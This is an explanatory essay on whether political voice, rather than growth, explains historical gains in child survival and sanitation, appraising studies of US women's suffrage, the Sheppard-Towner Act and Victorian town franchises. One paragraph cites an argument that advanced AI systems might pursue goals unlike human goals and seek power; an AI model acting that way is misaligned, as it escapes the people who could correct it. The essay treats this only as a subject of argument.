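# Political voice as an explanation of why economic growth came with better health, safety and air

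## The claim, the rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Economic growth is the increase over time in an economy's output of goods and services, which governments measure as gross domestic product (GDP). Over the past two centuries, output has multiplied across most of the world, and many things that GDP does not count have also improved. More children survive, fewer people die at work, and the air over many industrial cities is cleaner than it was a few generations ago. These improvements are called co-benefits of growth because they accompanied it, but the term does not imply that growth caused them. Why they happened is disputed, and the answer matters to anyone who uses the history of growth as a guide to other cases in which something powerful pursues a narrow target.

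The largest co-benefit is probably the survival of children. According to Our World in Data, a publisher of long-run statistics, about half of all children once died before growing up. The worldwide share was one in four in 1950 and is now about 4%. The rate has fallen in every country, to about 0.3% in several. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that deaths under the age of five have more than halved since 2000, but that the pace of reduction has slowed by over 60% since 2015. World output kept rising in most of those later years, so a given rise in output does not bring a fixed improvement in child survival.

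### The argument from growth

An optimizer is any person, firm, state or machine that pushes a chosen measure as high as it can. An incomplete objective is a target that leaves out some of what people care about. An old worry about optimizers with incomplete objectives is that they will sacrifice whatever the objective omits, and there are formal models in which they do exactly that. The history of growth looks like a counterexample. Put as an argument, it runs:

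1. For two centuries, economies pursued output.
2. Output leaves out health, safety and clean air.
3. Health, safety and the air nevertheless improved.
4. Therefore, pursuing an incomplete objective need not ruin what the objective leaves out.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. The statisticians who compile GDP routinely advise against reading it as a direct measure of well-being, as the United Nations notes in a draft of its 2025 rules for national accounts, but people routinely do so anyway. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists GDP and welfare alongside test scores and education, and step counts and health, as cases where people care about one thing and measure another. GDP does count spending on health, such as a nurse's wages and the price of a vaccine, but it does not count the lives saved as a result.

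Premise 3 is true over two centuries but false over some shorter periods. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP says growth contributed indirectly to longer lives and lower infant mortality. But the group also describes the Industrial Revolution as a cautionary tale, in which average incomes eventually rose while many people's living standards stagnated for decades and working conditions got worse. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that the long run is what matters, but the argument as it stands doesn't explain what changed between the bad decades and the good ones.

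Premise 1 is the weakest of the three. GDP is a twentieth-century statistic, so no Victorian minister or mill owner could have tried to maximise it. Nor is it clear that anyone has done so since. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues this in reply to the US vice-president, JD Vance, who had complained that the government preoccupies itself with GDP at the expense of well-being. Of 17 bills since 2000 for which official scorekeepers estimated an effect on GDP, only four passed, and the scorekeepers expected one of those to lower output in the long term. They projected higher output from nine of the 13 that failed. A count of 17 bills is weak evidence, since a bill can fail for many reasons. Cato's other examples are harder to dismiss. A government that cared only about output would not pay for large transfers to the old and the poor, keep oil drillers out of national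 parks, or delay building projects for environmental review.

What follows if this is right? The same article accepts that GDP goes closely with life expectancy and sanitation, so premises 2 and 3 survive. But the record is then one of half-hearted optimization, and half-hearted optimization that turned out well is poor evidence that the wholehearted kind would. The natural repair is to weaken premise 1: firms pursued profit, often ruthlessly, and governments favoured growth while also attending to other things. That version is plausible. It also invites the question of why governments attended to the other things, and one obvious answer is that voters made them. (The Cato Institute's own answer is less flattering. It blames special interests that win favours at everyone else's expense, which is a useful reminder that the people with most influence over a government need not be the people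 whom a decision hurts.)

A similar argument appears in the debate about AI. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* takes a standard argument that advanced AI would be catastrophic and substitutes corporations for AI systems. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from human goals, seek power, and do things far beyond any individual. By the same logic they should already have ruined the future, but other people and organised groups have so far been able to handle the trouble they cause. The essay considers the objection that corporations are a special case, partly because they consist of human beings and so people can restrain them somewhat. It fairly answers that if such facts make the difference, the argument about AI has to include them. The reply from political voice is an attempt to identify one such fact and say precisely what it contributed.

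### The reply from political voice

A factory that burns cheap coal keeps its costs low and fills its neighbours' lungs with smoke. The smoke is an omitted cost, meaning a harm that the decision-maker's target does not count. The neighbours are the affected people, meaning those who bear an omitted cost. Political voice is the power of affected people to change a decision by voting, organising, striking, suing or protesting. The reply to the argument from growth is that political voice, not the pursuit of output, produced the co-benefits. On this account, the neighbours' lungs were spared because they got a smoke law passed, and the factory went on pursuing profit within that law.

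If the reply is correct, the conclusion does not follow from premises 1–3. Growth would then have involved incomplete objectives and a force that corrected for them, so its history would offer little reassurance about an optimizer that no such force can correct.

The term "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished two ways people can respond when an organisation lets them down. They can leave, as a customer does by buying elsewhere or a worker by resigning, which he called exit. Or they can stay and try to change what the organisation does, which he called voice. Where markets work well, exit is easy. Voice is usually harder because it takes time, effort and sometimes money, and organisations may punish their critics. A person who complains alone will often put more into the complaint than she could gain from its success, so voice usually depends on many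 people acting together. Ballots, unions and courts matter so much to the reply because they make it easier for a large number of people to object at once.

Most political voice works because the affected people have leverage, the ability to make a decision-maker worse off by withholding something it needs, such as labour, taxes or votes. Exit also gives people leverage, so conditions can improve without political voice. If a mine is dangerous and miners can find work elsewhere, the owner must either pay more or make the mine safer. But exit does not help with many omitted costs. A family may be too poor to leave a smoky town, and a child cannot choose a different water supply.

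The definition of political voice covers lawsuits and street protests as well as elections, since all of them can stop a factory from polluting. But people complain in every society, and if every complaint that reaches a ruler counts as political voice, no case could ever count as evidence against the explanation. The power to change a decision therefore has to be identifiable before looking at whether the decision changed, such as a legal right to vote, a union with members, a court that hears the claim, or a protest that officials had reason to fear.

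### Four channels from growth to co-benefits

Political voice is only one way a good nobody was aiming at can improve while output rises. Four of these ways matter here.

One rival explanation is higher private incomes. Richer families buy more food, warmer and less crowded houses, soap, and cleaner fuel than coal or dung. Their children are then more likely to survive, even without any public decision.

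One rival explanation is new knowledge. Once doctors know how cholera spreads or how to vaccinate against measles, a society can save more lives at the same income. Growth helps pay for research, but knowledge also crosses borders, so a poor country can use a vaccine that a rich one developed.

*The optimizer's own interest.* A healthy worker produces more than a sick one, so an employer may fence off a machine, or a state may drain a marsh, purely to raise output. If miners can leave for a better mine, an owner who wants to keep them also has a selfish reason to protect them. This channel is the most favourable to the argument from growth, since the omitted good improves precisely because it serves the target, but it protects people only as far as the optimizer needs them.

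*Political voice.* Affected people force a decision that the optimizer would not otherwise have made.

Few co-benefits come through a single channel. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* explains that many things have to go right at once before child mortality gets very low. WHO describes most of the remaining child deaths as preventable with proven, cheap interventions and access to good care. Since these children die even though the knowledge to save them exists, knowledge alone cannot be enough to prevent such deaths.

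A sewer illustrates how channels combine. Growth gives a town the money for one, and engineers know how to build it, but the ratepayers who would have to fund it live uphill, have clean wells, and refuse. Then the people downhill get the vote, and the town builds the sewer. The UN group's remark that growth enabled governments to invest in health systems fits this story, because being able to invest does not make a government do so. Historians have argued for decades over how much of the fall in deaths came from higher incomes and how much from public health measures. Even if public health measures explained all of it, the question of who made governments act would remain open.

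When two causes work only together, it is a mistake to ask what share of the result belongs to each. Suppose that town's sewer prevents 30 child deaths a year, and that it would not exist without both the money from growth and the vote. Without either one, all 30 children would die, so each cause gets credit for preventing 30 deaths. Adding the two gives 60, twice the number of deaths the sewer prevents.

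Political voice is *necessary* for a co-benefit if the co-benefit would not have come without it, and *sufficient* if it would have brought the co-benefit whatever else was the case. In the sewer story, the vote and the money were each necessary, but neither was sufficient. Critics of the reply can easily attack the wrong claim. High child mortality in poor democracies is no objection, because it shows only that voice is not sufficient, and the reply does not require it to be. A co-benefit that arrived where affected people had no voice at all is a much more serious objection, because it refutes the claim that voice is necessary for every co-benefit. Voice could still have been necessary for some co-benefits, perhaps important ones, but a defender of the reply who retreats to this weaker claim needs to say which ones.

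### Three tests

Incomes, knowledge and voting rights usually rise together, so the fall in child deaths as countries became rich and democratic does not show how much each contributed. Cases in which only one of them changed can separate their effects.

Sometimes political voice changes while income does not. A law that widens the franchise (the right to vote, and the share of people who hold it) takes effect on a particular day, and incomes and medical knowledge are the same the next morning. If public health spending then jumps and child deaths fall, the wider vote is a good candidate for the cause. But perhaps legislators extended the vote because opinion had already turned in favour of the poor, and that shift in opinion would have brought clean water even without the law.

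Next are cases where *income rises while voice does not*. If a co-benefit still arrives, it did not need political voice, which supports the argument from growth, while its absence supports the reply. These cases require some care, because rulers who face no election may still fear a riot, and a country without voting rights can import medicines and standards developed in countries with voting rights. In that case, voice abroad contributed to the benefit.

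Finally, there are cases in which *the same activity harms people inside and outside the electorate*. For example, a power station beside a national border may send equal amounts of smoke to either side. It has one owner and one technology, so differences in wealth or knowledge cannot explain why he would protect people on one side and not the other. If the government makes him clean up only when the wind blows toward its own voters, political voice is the likely reason. But the owner may also need his workers, who live on the voters' side, or people may care more about their compatriots, whether or not those compatriots can vote.

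### Two research designs

Researchers have two standard ways of making such comparisons more exact.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that adopted a measure with the change in places that had not yet done so. Take two invented towns, Northbridge and Southbridge. Northbridge widens its franchise and Southbridge does not. Over the next ten years child deaths in Northbridge fall from 200 to 160 per thousand births, and in Southbridge from 190 to 175. Northbridge's fall of 40 is not the effect of the vote, because something was also lowering deaths where the franchise stayed as it was. The estimate subtracts one change from the other:

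(160 − 200) − (175 − 190) = −40 + 15 = −25

By this calculation, the wider franchise prevented 25 deaths per thousand births. The towns can start at different levels, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Northbridge would also have seen a fall of 15 without the reform. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but a researcher can check whether the two towns moved in parallel in the years before the reform. The researcher can also use many towns that reformed at different dates, so that a change in one town, such as the arrival of a good new doctor in Northbridge, does not determine the result.

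Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that decided which ones got a policy. Suppose a national law widens the franchise only in towns with more than 10,000 inhabitants. A town of 10,100 is much like a town of 9,900 apart from the new law. If child deaths are afterwards sharply lower just above the cutoff than just below it, the law is the likely cause, provided towns could not manipulate their population counts to choose their side and no other law used the same cutoff. The estimate is good for towns of about that size but may be quite wrong for a city of a million.

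Neither design settles everything in dispute. Child deaths in Southbridge fell by 15 without any change in its franchise, and the subtraction removes that fall without explaining it. Higher incomes or a new vaccine may have caused it. A national parliament that answered to voters in other towns may also have caused it, in which case political voice lowered deaths in both places and the estimate of 25 is too small. Learning what happens when affected people have no vote anywhere in the country requires studying countries where that was so.

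## Women's suffrage and child deaths in the United States

American women won the vote at different times in different states. The territories of Wyoming and Utah let them vote in 1869 and 1870. By 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment forbade states to exclude voters on grounds of sex, 29 of the 48 states had given women at least a partial vote. Women in Washington State could vote from 1910, ten years before women of the same age and income in Virginia, although the same medical knowledge was available in both states. Because the dates varied, researchers can look for the effect of women's votes separately from the effects of knowledge and income.

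In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, the Stanford economist Grant Miller (2008) argues that many children survived because women could vote. By his account, women's suffrage changed how legislators voted and led local governments to spend more on public health. The money paid for door-to-door campaigns in which nurses taught hygiene, and fewer children died of the diseases that hygiene prevents. He estimates that child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

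These laws gave the vote to women, who tend to put more weight on child welfare than men do. Children still could not vote, so this is an indirect form of political voice, in which some people gain the power to protect others they care about.

### How Miller estimates the effect

Miller uses difference-in-differences, with many states in place of two towns. Leaving out some controls, his equation for each age group, state and year is:

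ln(deaths) = α + β × vote + state effect + year effect + state trend + error

"Vote" is 1 if women can legally vote in that state and year, and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as New York having far more children than Vermont. The year effect removes anything that affected all states at once, such as a national epidemic. The state trend removes any steady rise or fall within a state. β then measures any break in deaths that coincides with the suffrage law. Because deaths are in logarithms, a β of −0.10 means roughly 10% fewer deaths.

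The Census Bureau published death statistics only for states with adequate records, which numbered ten in 1900 and 48 by 1933. Miller therefore cannot compare deaths in Wyoming before and after 1869, and the estimates rely on suffrage laws passed after 1900. Miller also has to use numbers of deaths instead of death rates, because nobody counted each state's children every year.

### From the ballot to the doorstep

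Women used their new right to vote. The economists John Lott and Lawrence Kenny reported in 1999 that the share of adults who voted rose by about half immediately after suffrage. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, re-examined presidential elections and found a 56% rise in the year after suffrage. They estimated that women voted at roughly half the rate of men.

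Legislators responded to women's suffrage, at least in the Senate. Miller's *Online Data Appendix Supplement* gives an increase of about a quarter in votes for progressive bills among senators whose states had enfranchised women. The estimate for the House of Representatives is about 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is odd, because members of the House face the voters every two years and senators only every six, so fear of new voters should be at least as strong in the House. Yet individual senators do seem to have acted out of fear of the voters. Kose and colleagues find that newly elected senators voted for more progressive bills, while those already in office switched from voting no to abstaining rather than to voting yes.

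City health spending needs separate evidence, because Congress doesn't set city budgets. *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), an early draft of the study, estimates that public health spending rose by about 20%. The published paper's figure is higher, and Kose and colleagues cite it as up to 36%. That figure is for city spending on charities, hospitals and corrections, a single heading that covers both clinics and prisons. In the supplement, the increase under this heading is at least 35% in every variation of the method Miller tries. Running costs under "health conservation and sanitation", the heading that sounds most like public health, rose by only about 6%. This estimate falls to about 4%, with a margin of error that includes zero, when he allows each region its own year-to-year changes.

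Using the larger number is defensible because cities often ran hygiene campaigns by paying charities that already sent nurses to poor families, so the money would appear under charities. But the budgets do not show how much of the extra money went to nurses and how much to jails. "Up to 36%" is therefore best read as a rise in a broad category of welfare spending that included the hygiene campaigns.

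After women gained the vote, state spending on social services, which included state health boards, also rose by about 23%, while total state spending did not detectably rise. Lott and Kenny had found that suffrage made state government bigger, but their analysis included suffrage laws from before 1900. Miller adds that social services were a small part of state budgets, so an increase there could easily go undetected in the total.

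The campaigns mostly taught people to boil milk and water, wash their hands and food, breastfeed, and keep meat cold. This advice seems obvious now but was not in 1900, when bacteriology was a young science. A mother who had never heard of germs had little reason to boil milk that smelled fine. The knowledge existed in laboratories and medical schools, but somebody had to teach it to mothers.

The evidence for this step comes mainly from historians' accounts of the campaigns. Figures from 68 American cities in the 1920s offer some support, since infant and child deaths fell where spending on health education rose, but the fall took about two years to appear. Miller's graphs show deaths dropping by 5–10% in the same year as the suffrage law, which leaves little time for a legislature to vote money, a city to hire nurses and the nurses to change how families live.

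### What the children no longer died of

If rising incomes had saved these children, deaths from many causes should have fallen, among adults as well as children, because better-fed families resist tuberculosis and pneumonia as well as diarrhoea. Miller finds no detectable change in adult deaths, and a detectable fall in only three of 19 causes of death. In the draft, deaths from diphtheria fell by 24%, deaths from meningitis by 23%, and deaths from diarrhoea among children under two by 11%. All three were leading killers of children, and households or health departments could act against each with the methods of the time. Deaths from cancer, heart disease and accidents, which measures such as boiling milk would not prevent, hardly changed.

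This pattern is the best evidence that suffrage worked through hygiene. Any rival explanation needs a cause that arrived at the same time as the vote and spared children from these infections but did little for anyone else. Neither a general rise in prosperity nor a general improvement in medicine fits the pattern.

The pattern is less clear than the published abstract suggests, though. Miller tested 19 causes of death at a lenient 10% significance threshold, so about two would pass by chance even if suffrage had no effect. Three childhood infections are unlikely to have passed by chance alone, but the individual results are fragile. The estimated fall in meningitis deaths shrinks from 23% to about 5% when Miller controls for changing conditions in each state, such as literacy and city growth. Deaths from typhoid, which spreads through dirty water and food, fell by only about 6%, too little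 to distinguish from no change.

The reductions Miller detected in deaths from diphtheria and meningitis are also too small to explain his estimated fall in total deaths. Around 1900, diphtheria caused about 14% of deaths between the ages of five and fourteen, and meningitis caused about 5% of child deaths. If deaths from both fell by a quarter, total deaths in that age group would fall by less than 5%, but Miller estimates a fall of between 11% and 14%. Either most of the fall came from causes for which he could not detect a reduction, or his estimate of the total is too high. His estimates for pneumonia and tuberculosis are slightly negative, so several small reductions may together make up the difference. In that case, the abstract's claim that the reductions occurred exclusively among infections sensitive to hygiene is too strong.

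Diarrhoea killed many of the youngest children. Anderson, Rees and Wang (2020), in *The phenomenon of summer diarrhea and its waning, 1910–1930*, describe how deaths from it surged among American infants and children every summer in the first two decades of the twentieth century. The consensus is that cities eventually controlled the disease through public health measures, but nobody knows which pathogen caused it, so it is hard to be sure which measure worked.

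### Whether something else lowered the deaths

Miller checks in several ways whether a shift in opinion, rather than the vote itself, lowered the deaths. One check compares deaths before each law with the expected level. In the two years before enactment, they differed by between −3% and +5% across age groups and sexes, and none of the differences is statistically significant. This is some evidence that deaths were not already falling. Over the six years before enactment, the estimates are less precise, and for children aged one to four they suggest deaths about 12% above the expected level. If deaths were unusually high before the law, part of the later fall might be a return to normal. The margin of error includes zero, but it also includes a distortion as large as the effect Miller reports.

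Miller also compares the nineteen states that had no women's suffrage law before 1920. Seven of them ratified the Nineteenth Amendment, and it imposed suffrage on the other twelve. If a sympathetic political climate were the cause, child deaths should have fallen where legislators wanted women to vote and not where they resisted. He finds no significant difference between the two groups. In nine of the ten combinations of age and sex, deaths fell by the same amount or by less in the states that ratified. The standard errors are about as large as the main effect, so the comparison cannot rule out a moderately larger fall in those states, but it makes it hard to believe that sympathetic legislators caused the whole effect.

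The failed campaigns help separate the effect of the vote from the effect of organising. In many states, supporters of suffrage forced a referendum or a debate at a constitutional convention and lost. Women there had organised and marched but still could not vote. These campaigns were not followed by the fall in deaths or the other benefits that came after women won the vote. Only one of 34 estimates for deaths, spending and Senate votes is statistically significant, about what chance would produce. This does not mean that women's clubs achieved nothing in their years of campaigning for clean milk and better sanitation before suffrage.

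Suffrage dates have no clear relation to the dates of other reforms, such as prohibition, mothers' pensions and limits on women's working hours. Miller also finds no sign that women had fewer children after suffrage or that families moved because of it. Either could have changed the number of deaths without making any child safer.

The headline range depends partly on the method. When Miller compares each state only with others in its own region, the estimated falls in deaths among children aged one to nineteen shrink from roughly 7–14% to 6–9%. When he drops the states where women first voted in 1920, most of the estimated effects remain, but the one for boys aged five to nine disappears. An effect somewhat below 10% seems easier to defend than one of 15%.

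A more technical concern, raised after the paper came out, is that when places adopt a law at different dates, the standard equation sometimes uses early adopters as the comparison group for late ones. Suppose that Washington gives women the vote in 1910 and its child deaths are still falling as a result in 1920, when Virginia follows. The equation subtracts Washington's continuing fall from Virginia's, as if Virginia's deaths would have fallen by that much anyway, which makes Virginia's gain look too small. The problem is acute here because every state had women's suffrage after 1920. The bias is small if the effect arrives at once and then stays constant, and Miller does find that the effect changed little over ten years, except among older children, for whom the gains may have faded. Econometricians have since developed estimators that avoid such comparisons, but no one appears to have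 applied them to Miller's mortality result, so its size remains less certain than its prominence in the literature might suggest.

### How much of the decline was due to suffrage

Even if the estimate is right, suffrage explains only a small part of the fall in child deaths. In American cities in 1900, one child in five died before the age of five. By the late 1930s that risk was 65% lower. In a draft, Miller attributed nearly 10% of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930 to suffrage, and the figure in the published paper is about 10%. The share is small because deaths were falling steeply in every state, and because women in much of the country could vote for only ten of those thirty years.

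| Age | Fall in death rate, 1900–1930 | Share of the fall due to suffrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 72% | 5% |
| 5–9 | 59% | 10% |
| 10–14 | 48% | 13% |
| 15–19 | 42% | 10% |

The overall figure is about the simple average of the four shares in the draft. But far more children died between one and four than at the later ages, and there suffrage accounts for only 5%. An average weighted by deaths would be lower. It would be lower still if it included babies in their first year, who died in the greatest numbers and for whom Miller finds no significant effect. (His estimates for infants are reductions of about 5%, too imprecise to tell from zero. Kose and colleagues, with death counts separated by race, do find that infant mortality fell after suffrage among white families outside the South.)

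Knowledge and income surely explain much of the other 90% of the fall in child deaths. Miller's draft lists better nutrition, clean water, milk pasteurisation and personal hygiene among the explanations that historians have offered, and all of them needed either money or science. But politics may explain some of it too, since the year effects also remove the results of federal laws that women helped to pass. The estimate also leaves out whatever male voters had already obtained. For example, a city council that built a water filtration plant in 1905 answered to male voters, many of whom had children.

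The 10% also depended on bacteriology, without which the nurses would have had nothing useful to teach. Miller describes suffrage as helping children to benefit from scientific breakthroughs, which is a claim about how quickly and widely people used existing knowledge. On that reading, his study supports a limited version of the political voice explanation. Votes were necessary for some of the fall in child deaths, but most of it would apparently have happened without women's suffrage.

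### The Sheppard-Towner Act

The history of a single federal law shows the politics more clearly than statistical estimates do. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a history of American health policy in the early twentieth century, traces the law's origins to city programmes against contaminated milk. In 1909 reformers formed a national association to prevent infant deaths. One of its first demands was better death records, because no one knew how many babies were dying. In 1912 Congress created the Children's Bureau to investigate and report on child welfare. The Bureau's research then strengthened the case for federal funding.

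In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the Bureau a little over a million dollars a year, or about a cent per American, for five years. Over seven years the programme distributed more than 22 million pieces of literature, held 183,252 health conferences, set up 2,978 permanent prenatal centres and visited over three million homes.

The Nineteenth Amendment had just given women nationwide the vote, and nobody yet knew how they would use it. Miller quotes the historian J. Stanley Lemons, who wrote that the "principal force moving Congress was fear of being punished at the polls." Politicians thought women might vote as a bloc, and they had some grounds for worry. Kose and colleagues recount that George Tucker, a former opponent of suffrage, lost the 1921 contest for governor of Virginia after the League of Women Voters backed his rival.

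Women did not vote as a bloc. They turned out less than men, and those who voted divided between the parties much as men did. Congress let the Act lapse in 1929, and the usual explanation is that politicians no longer feared women's votes. But the American Medical Association, which represented doctors, had also fought the Act from the start, and its well-organised opposition may explain the lapse as much as women's voting does. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes more generally that some of women's early gains in public spending were later reversed. Her work, as cited by Kose and colleagues, indicates that women's votes helped elect less conservative legislators, so the lack of a national bloc does not mean the votes had no effect.

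If the usual account is right, the programme depended on women's electoral leverage, which politicians had overestimated. Women kept the vote after 1929 but lost the programme, so the legal right to vote was not enough to keep even a cheap and popular measure in place without a credible threat to use it. The national Act also lies outside Miller's main estimate, because it began everywhere at about the same time and the year effects absorb it. He measures what states and cities did, and the improvement in younger children's survival shows little sign of reversing in the decade after a suffrage law.

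### Children whose mothers could not vote

Kose and colleagues studied whether suffrage also changed children's schooling, and their results raise the question of whom political voice protects. They compared people who were fifteen or younger when their state enfranchised women with people who were already older. School spending rose by 13.9% on average within five years of suffrage. White children in the South who spent their whole childhood under women's suffrage gained about one year of schooling, on top of an average of eight. White children in the Northeast and West, who already averaged nine years, gained between 0.3 and 0.5 of a year.

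Black children gained 0.9 years of schooling, on an average of only 5.2. Yet most of their mothers could not vote, because Southern states kept Black citizens from the polls with literacy tests, poll taxes and the threat of violence. How did women's suffrage help children whose mothers could not vote?

Black schools gained partly because school money followed established formulas and habits, so some of any increase reached them even where officials did not want to help them. When local education spending in the South grew by 10%, spending on white schools grew by 10% and spending on Black schools by 5.2–6.3%. The increases for Black schools probably led to more learning because these schools had so little to begin with. Black women's organisations also occasionally persuaded white women's organisations to ask for money on their behalf, as they did for a girls' school in South Carolina.

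The gains were unequal by race. Carruthers and Wanamaker's *Municipal Housekeeping*, a study of Southern schools, attributes up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment. White schools gained far more than Black schools, so suffrage widened the gap between them. Kose and colleagues find higher earnings for most groups with more schooling, but not for Southern Black workers, probably because of poor schools and discrimination by employers.

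This is a problem for the reply from political voice if that reply is that people without a voice get nothing. They got something here, because a benefit that voters demanded for themselves was hard to withhold completely from others. But they got about half as much of the new money in percentage terms, and only because other people had votes, so the result gives little support to the argument from growth.

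### Mothers, votes and the first antibiotics

Suffrage did not at first reduce deaths in childbirth; Miller estimates that its effect was almost exactly zero. Many of these women died of bacterial infections contracted during or after delivery. Women could demand better care, but doctors had no drug that could cure these infections until the late 1930s.

Sulfa drugs, the first antibiotics, reached the United States in 1937 and worked against these infections. By then women could vote in every state. Yet maternal deaths fell further in states that had enfranchised women before the Nineteenth Amendment than in states where women gained the vote only through it. Economists who compared the two groups suggest that a longer history of women in politics had made people more willing to accept treatments that improved women's health, and quicker to use them.

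The comparison is weaker than Miller's in one respect, because the early states were disproportionately in the West and may have differed in hospitals, distances or attitudes to medicine in ways that affected how fast a new drug spread. The proposed mechanism is also harder to check than a budget. Still, the two results fit together well. Suffrage without the drug made no measurable difference for mothers, and the drug helped them more where women had voted for longer.

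## Votes for the poor in Victorian towns and in Brazil

Women's votes helped American children partly because women tended to care more than men about child welfare. Poor voters are a harder case for the political voice explanation, because they suffer most from dirty water and a shortage of doctors but can least afford the taxes that pay for pipes and clinics. Does spending on their health go up when they gain an effective vote, meaning one that officials count?

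Victorian towns and Brazil provide unusually good evidence of how votes for the poor affect public spending. Between 1867 and 1900, the share of men who could vote for the council varied widely among towns in England and Wales and rose over time. In Brazil in 1998, a new voting machine suddenly allowed many people with little schooling to cast valid votes. Health spending rose in Brazil, but spending on water and sewers apparently fell in the Victorian towns once the poor could vote.

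### How Victorian towns paid for water and sewers

Rising incomes alone did not make these towns healthy. *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise* (Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, 2008) cites the historians Szreter and Mooney, who found that life expectancy at birth was lower in many towns in 1871 than in 1821, although real wages had risen in between.

Towns needed clean water and sewers because sewage that seeped into drinking water spread cholera and typhoid. Elected town councils were almost entirely responsible for providing them. Parliament allowed councils to build waterworks and borrow against future taxes, but central grants never exceeded 5% of a council's annual budget, and councils had to spend them on specified items such as police uniforms. Between 50% and 60% of revenue came from the rates, a local tax on property. The rates took a larger share of income from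 modest households than from rich ones, because a man with ten times his neighbour's income rarely lived in a house worth ten times as much.

The economist Jonathan Chapman reports in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (2024) that water supply, sewers and streets made up by far the largest part of councils' spending on public goods. He had found in articles from 2019 and 2022 that such spending contributed significantly to the decline in British mortality. A council that economised on sanitation therefore probably let more of its residents die. But the amount a council spent is only a rough guide to the lives it saved, because most sanitary investment before 1880 apparently went into water supply, and where a town had piped water but too few sewers, dirty water collected in cesspools and ashpits.

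### Who could vote for the council

From 1835, any male head of household could in principle vote for the council if he had lived in the town and paid rates there for two and a half years and had not taken poor relief in the past twelve months. These conditions shut out many poor men, who moved often and shared houses. Others paid their rates through the landlord (called compounding), and the law was unclear about whether that entitled them to vote, so local officials decided differently in different places. In 1865, the number of registered voters equalled 11% of adult men in one borough and 82% in another.

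National laws passed in 1869 and 1878 shortened the residence requirement and confirmed that tenants who paid their rates through their landlords (compounders) could vote. The 1869 law also gave the vote to women who headed households, though they remained a small part of the electorate. In the boroughs that Aidt and colleagues study, the average share of adult men with a vote rose from 29% in 1852 to 64.5% in 1884.

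A poor man with a vote still could not easily become a councillor. Until 1882 candidates had to own a certain amount of property. Even after that, councillors received no pay and met during working hours. Working men therefore had to choose among richer candidates.

### Why a rich minority might share the vote

Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage* (2004), offer a theory in which the rich had a reason to widen the vote even if nobody threatened them, whereas most accounts of the franchise assume that they gave way under pressure. When few people vote, politicians win by handing out favours to particular supporters. As the electorate grows, favours are spread too thinly to win an election, so politicians compete by offering programmes that benefit almost everyone, such as public works.

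Suppose that only ten rich men in a town have the vote, and the council has £1,000 to spend. It can build a sewer worth £120 to each voter, or give the money away in contracts and jobs. A candidate who promises the money to six of the ten can offer each about £167. All six prefer this to the sewer, so he wins. But the average voter gets only £100, because four of the ten get nothing. If 90 more people get the vote, a candidate needs 51 votes, and £1,000 divided among 51 voters is less than £20 each. The candidate who offers the sewer now wins, and the original ten are on average £20 better off. If they do not know in advance which of them would be among the six, they have good reason to share the vote.

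Lizzeri and Persico argue that the development of British public spending and political competition in the nineteenth century fits their theory. If they are right, the explanation from political voice is more complicated, because the poor would have received sewers in return for votes that they had only because it suited the rich. Comparisons between towns would also be harder to interpret, since a rich minority that already wanted sewers might have widened the local franchise to get them.

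Aidt and colleagues develop a different theory, in which the vote comes with a tax bill. Rich manufacturers want more sanitation than shopkeepers do, since a healthier town makes every business more productive and the manufacturers have more capital at stake. Giving shopkeepers the vote has two effects. There are more taxpayers to share the cost, which makes sanitation cheaper for each of them, but the people in control now gain less from it. In their model, spending falls if

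capital of a rich man ÷ capital of a shopkeeper > taxpayers after the reform ÷ taxpayers before it

In a town with 100 rich men and 400 shopkeepers, extending the vote to the shopkeepers multiplies the number of taxpayers by five, so spending falls only if each rich man has more than five times a shopkeeper's capital. When workers also gain the vote, spending rises again. Workers cannot afford to stand for election, but they can help rich candidates who favour sanitation defeat the shopkeepers.

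Their historical sources describe a similar contest. Shopkeepers, landlords and small manufacturers wanted low rates and became known as "economists". Their opponents, the "sanitarists", were mainly wealthy people and professionals. In many towns the council acted only when local businessmen saw a commercial advantage. Many factories needed reliable water, for example, so a town could get clean water because its manufacturers wanted it.

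### Two opposite findings on the same towns

Aidt and colleagues test their theory on 75 town councils in 1868, 1871 and 1886. They estimate how spending on sanitation and similar amenities changed as the share of men with a vote rose, controlling for lasting differences between towns. They find a U-shaped relationship, in which widening the franchise lowered spending until about 40% of men could vote and raised it after that. On these estimates, the lower middle class voted for lower spending, and the workers who gained the vote after them reversed the decline.

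Chapman finds almost the opposite. He follows 150 towns from 1867 to 1900, with 4,810 observations in all, and lets the data determine the shape of the relationship between spending and the share of men who can vote. Spending rises as the vote spreads from the rich to the middle class, peaks when about half of adult men can vote, and then falls. From the peak to the lowest point after it, taxes per head fall by about 15% of the median town's figure and spending falls by about 25%. The two studies agree on the direction only between 40% and 50%, where both find that spending rises as more men get the vote.

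Why do they differ? Chapman repeats the earlier analysis in an appendix and attributes the difference to his larger and more comprehensive data. This is plausible. Building a waterworks can make a council's spending jump for a year or two, so three scattered years give a patchy picture, and gaps in the records left Aidt and colleagues with between 55 and 69 towns for most of their estimates. One of their more careful tests, which uses national reforms and past voting rules to isolate the effect of the franchise, relies on only 77 observations from 35 towns. (There is also a puzzling sentence in the 2008 version of their paper. It describes 21 boroughs in which spending was lower under narrow and broad franchises than under middling ones. That is Chapman's pattern, not theirs.)

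Chapman's result seems the better guide, but his first test also has a weakness. A fast-growing town needs new sewers and has many newcomers who have not lived there long enough to vote. It would therefore have high spending and a narrow franchise even if poor voters had no effect on the council. Chapman adjusts for population growth and crowding, which should remove much of this problem, but no one can measure exactly how badly each town needed sewers.

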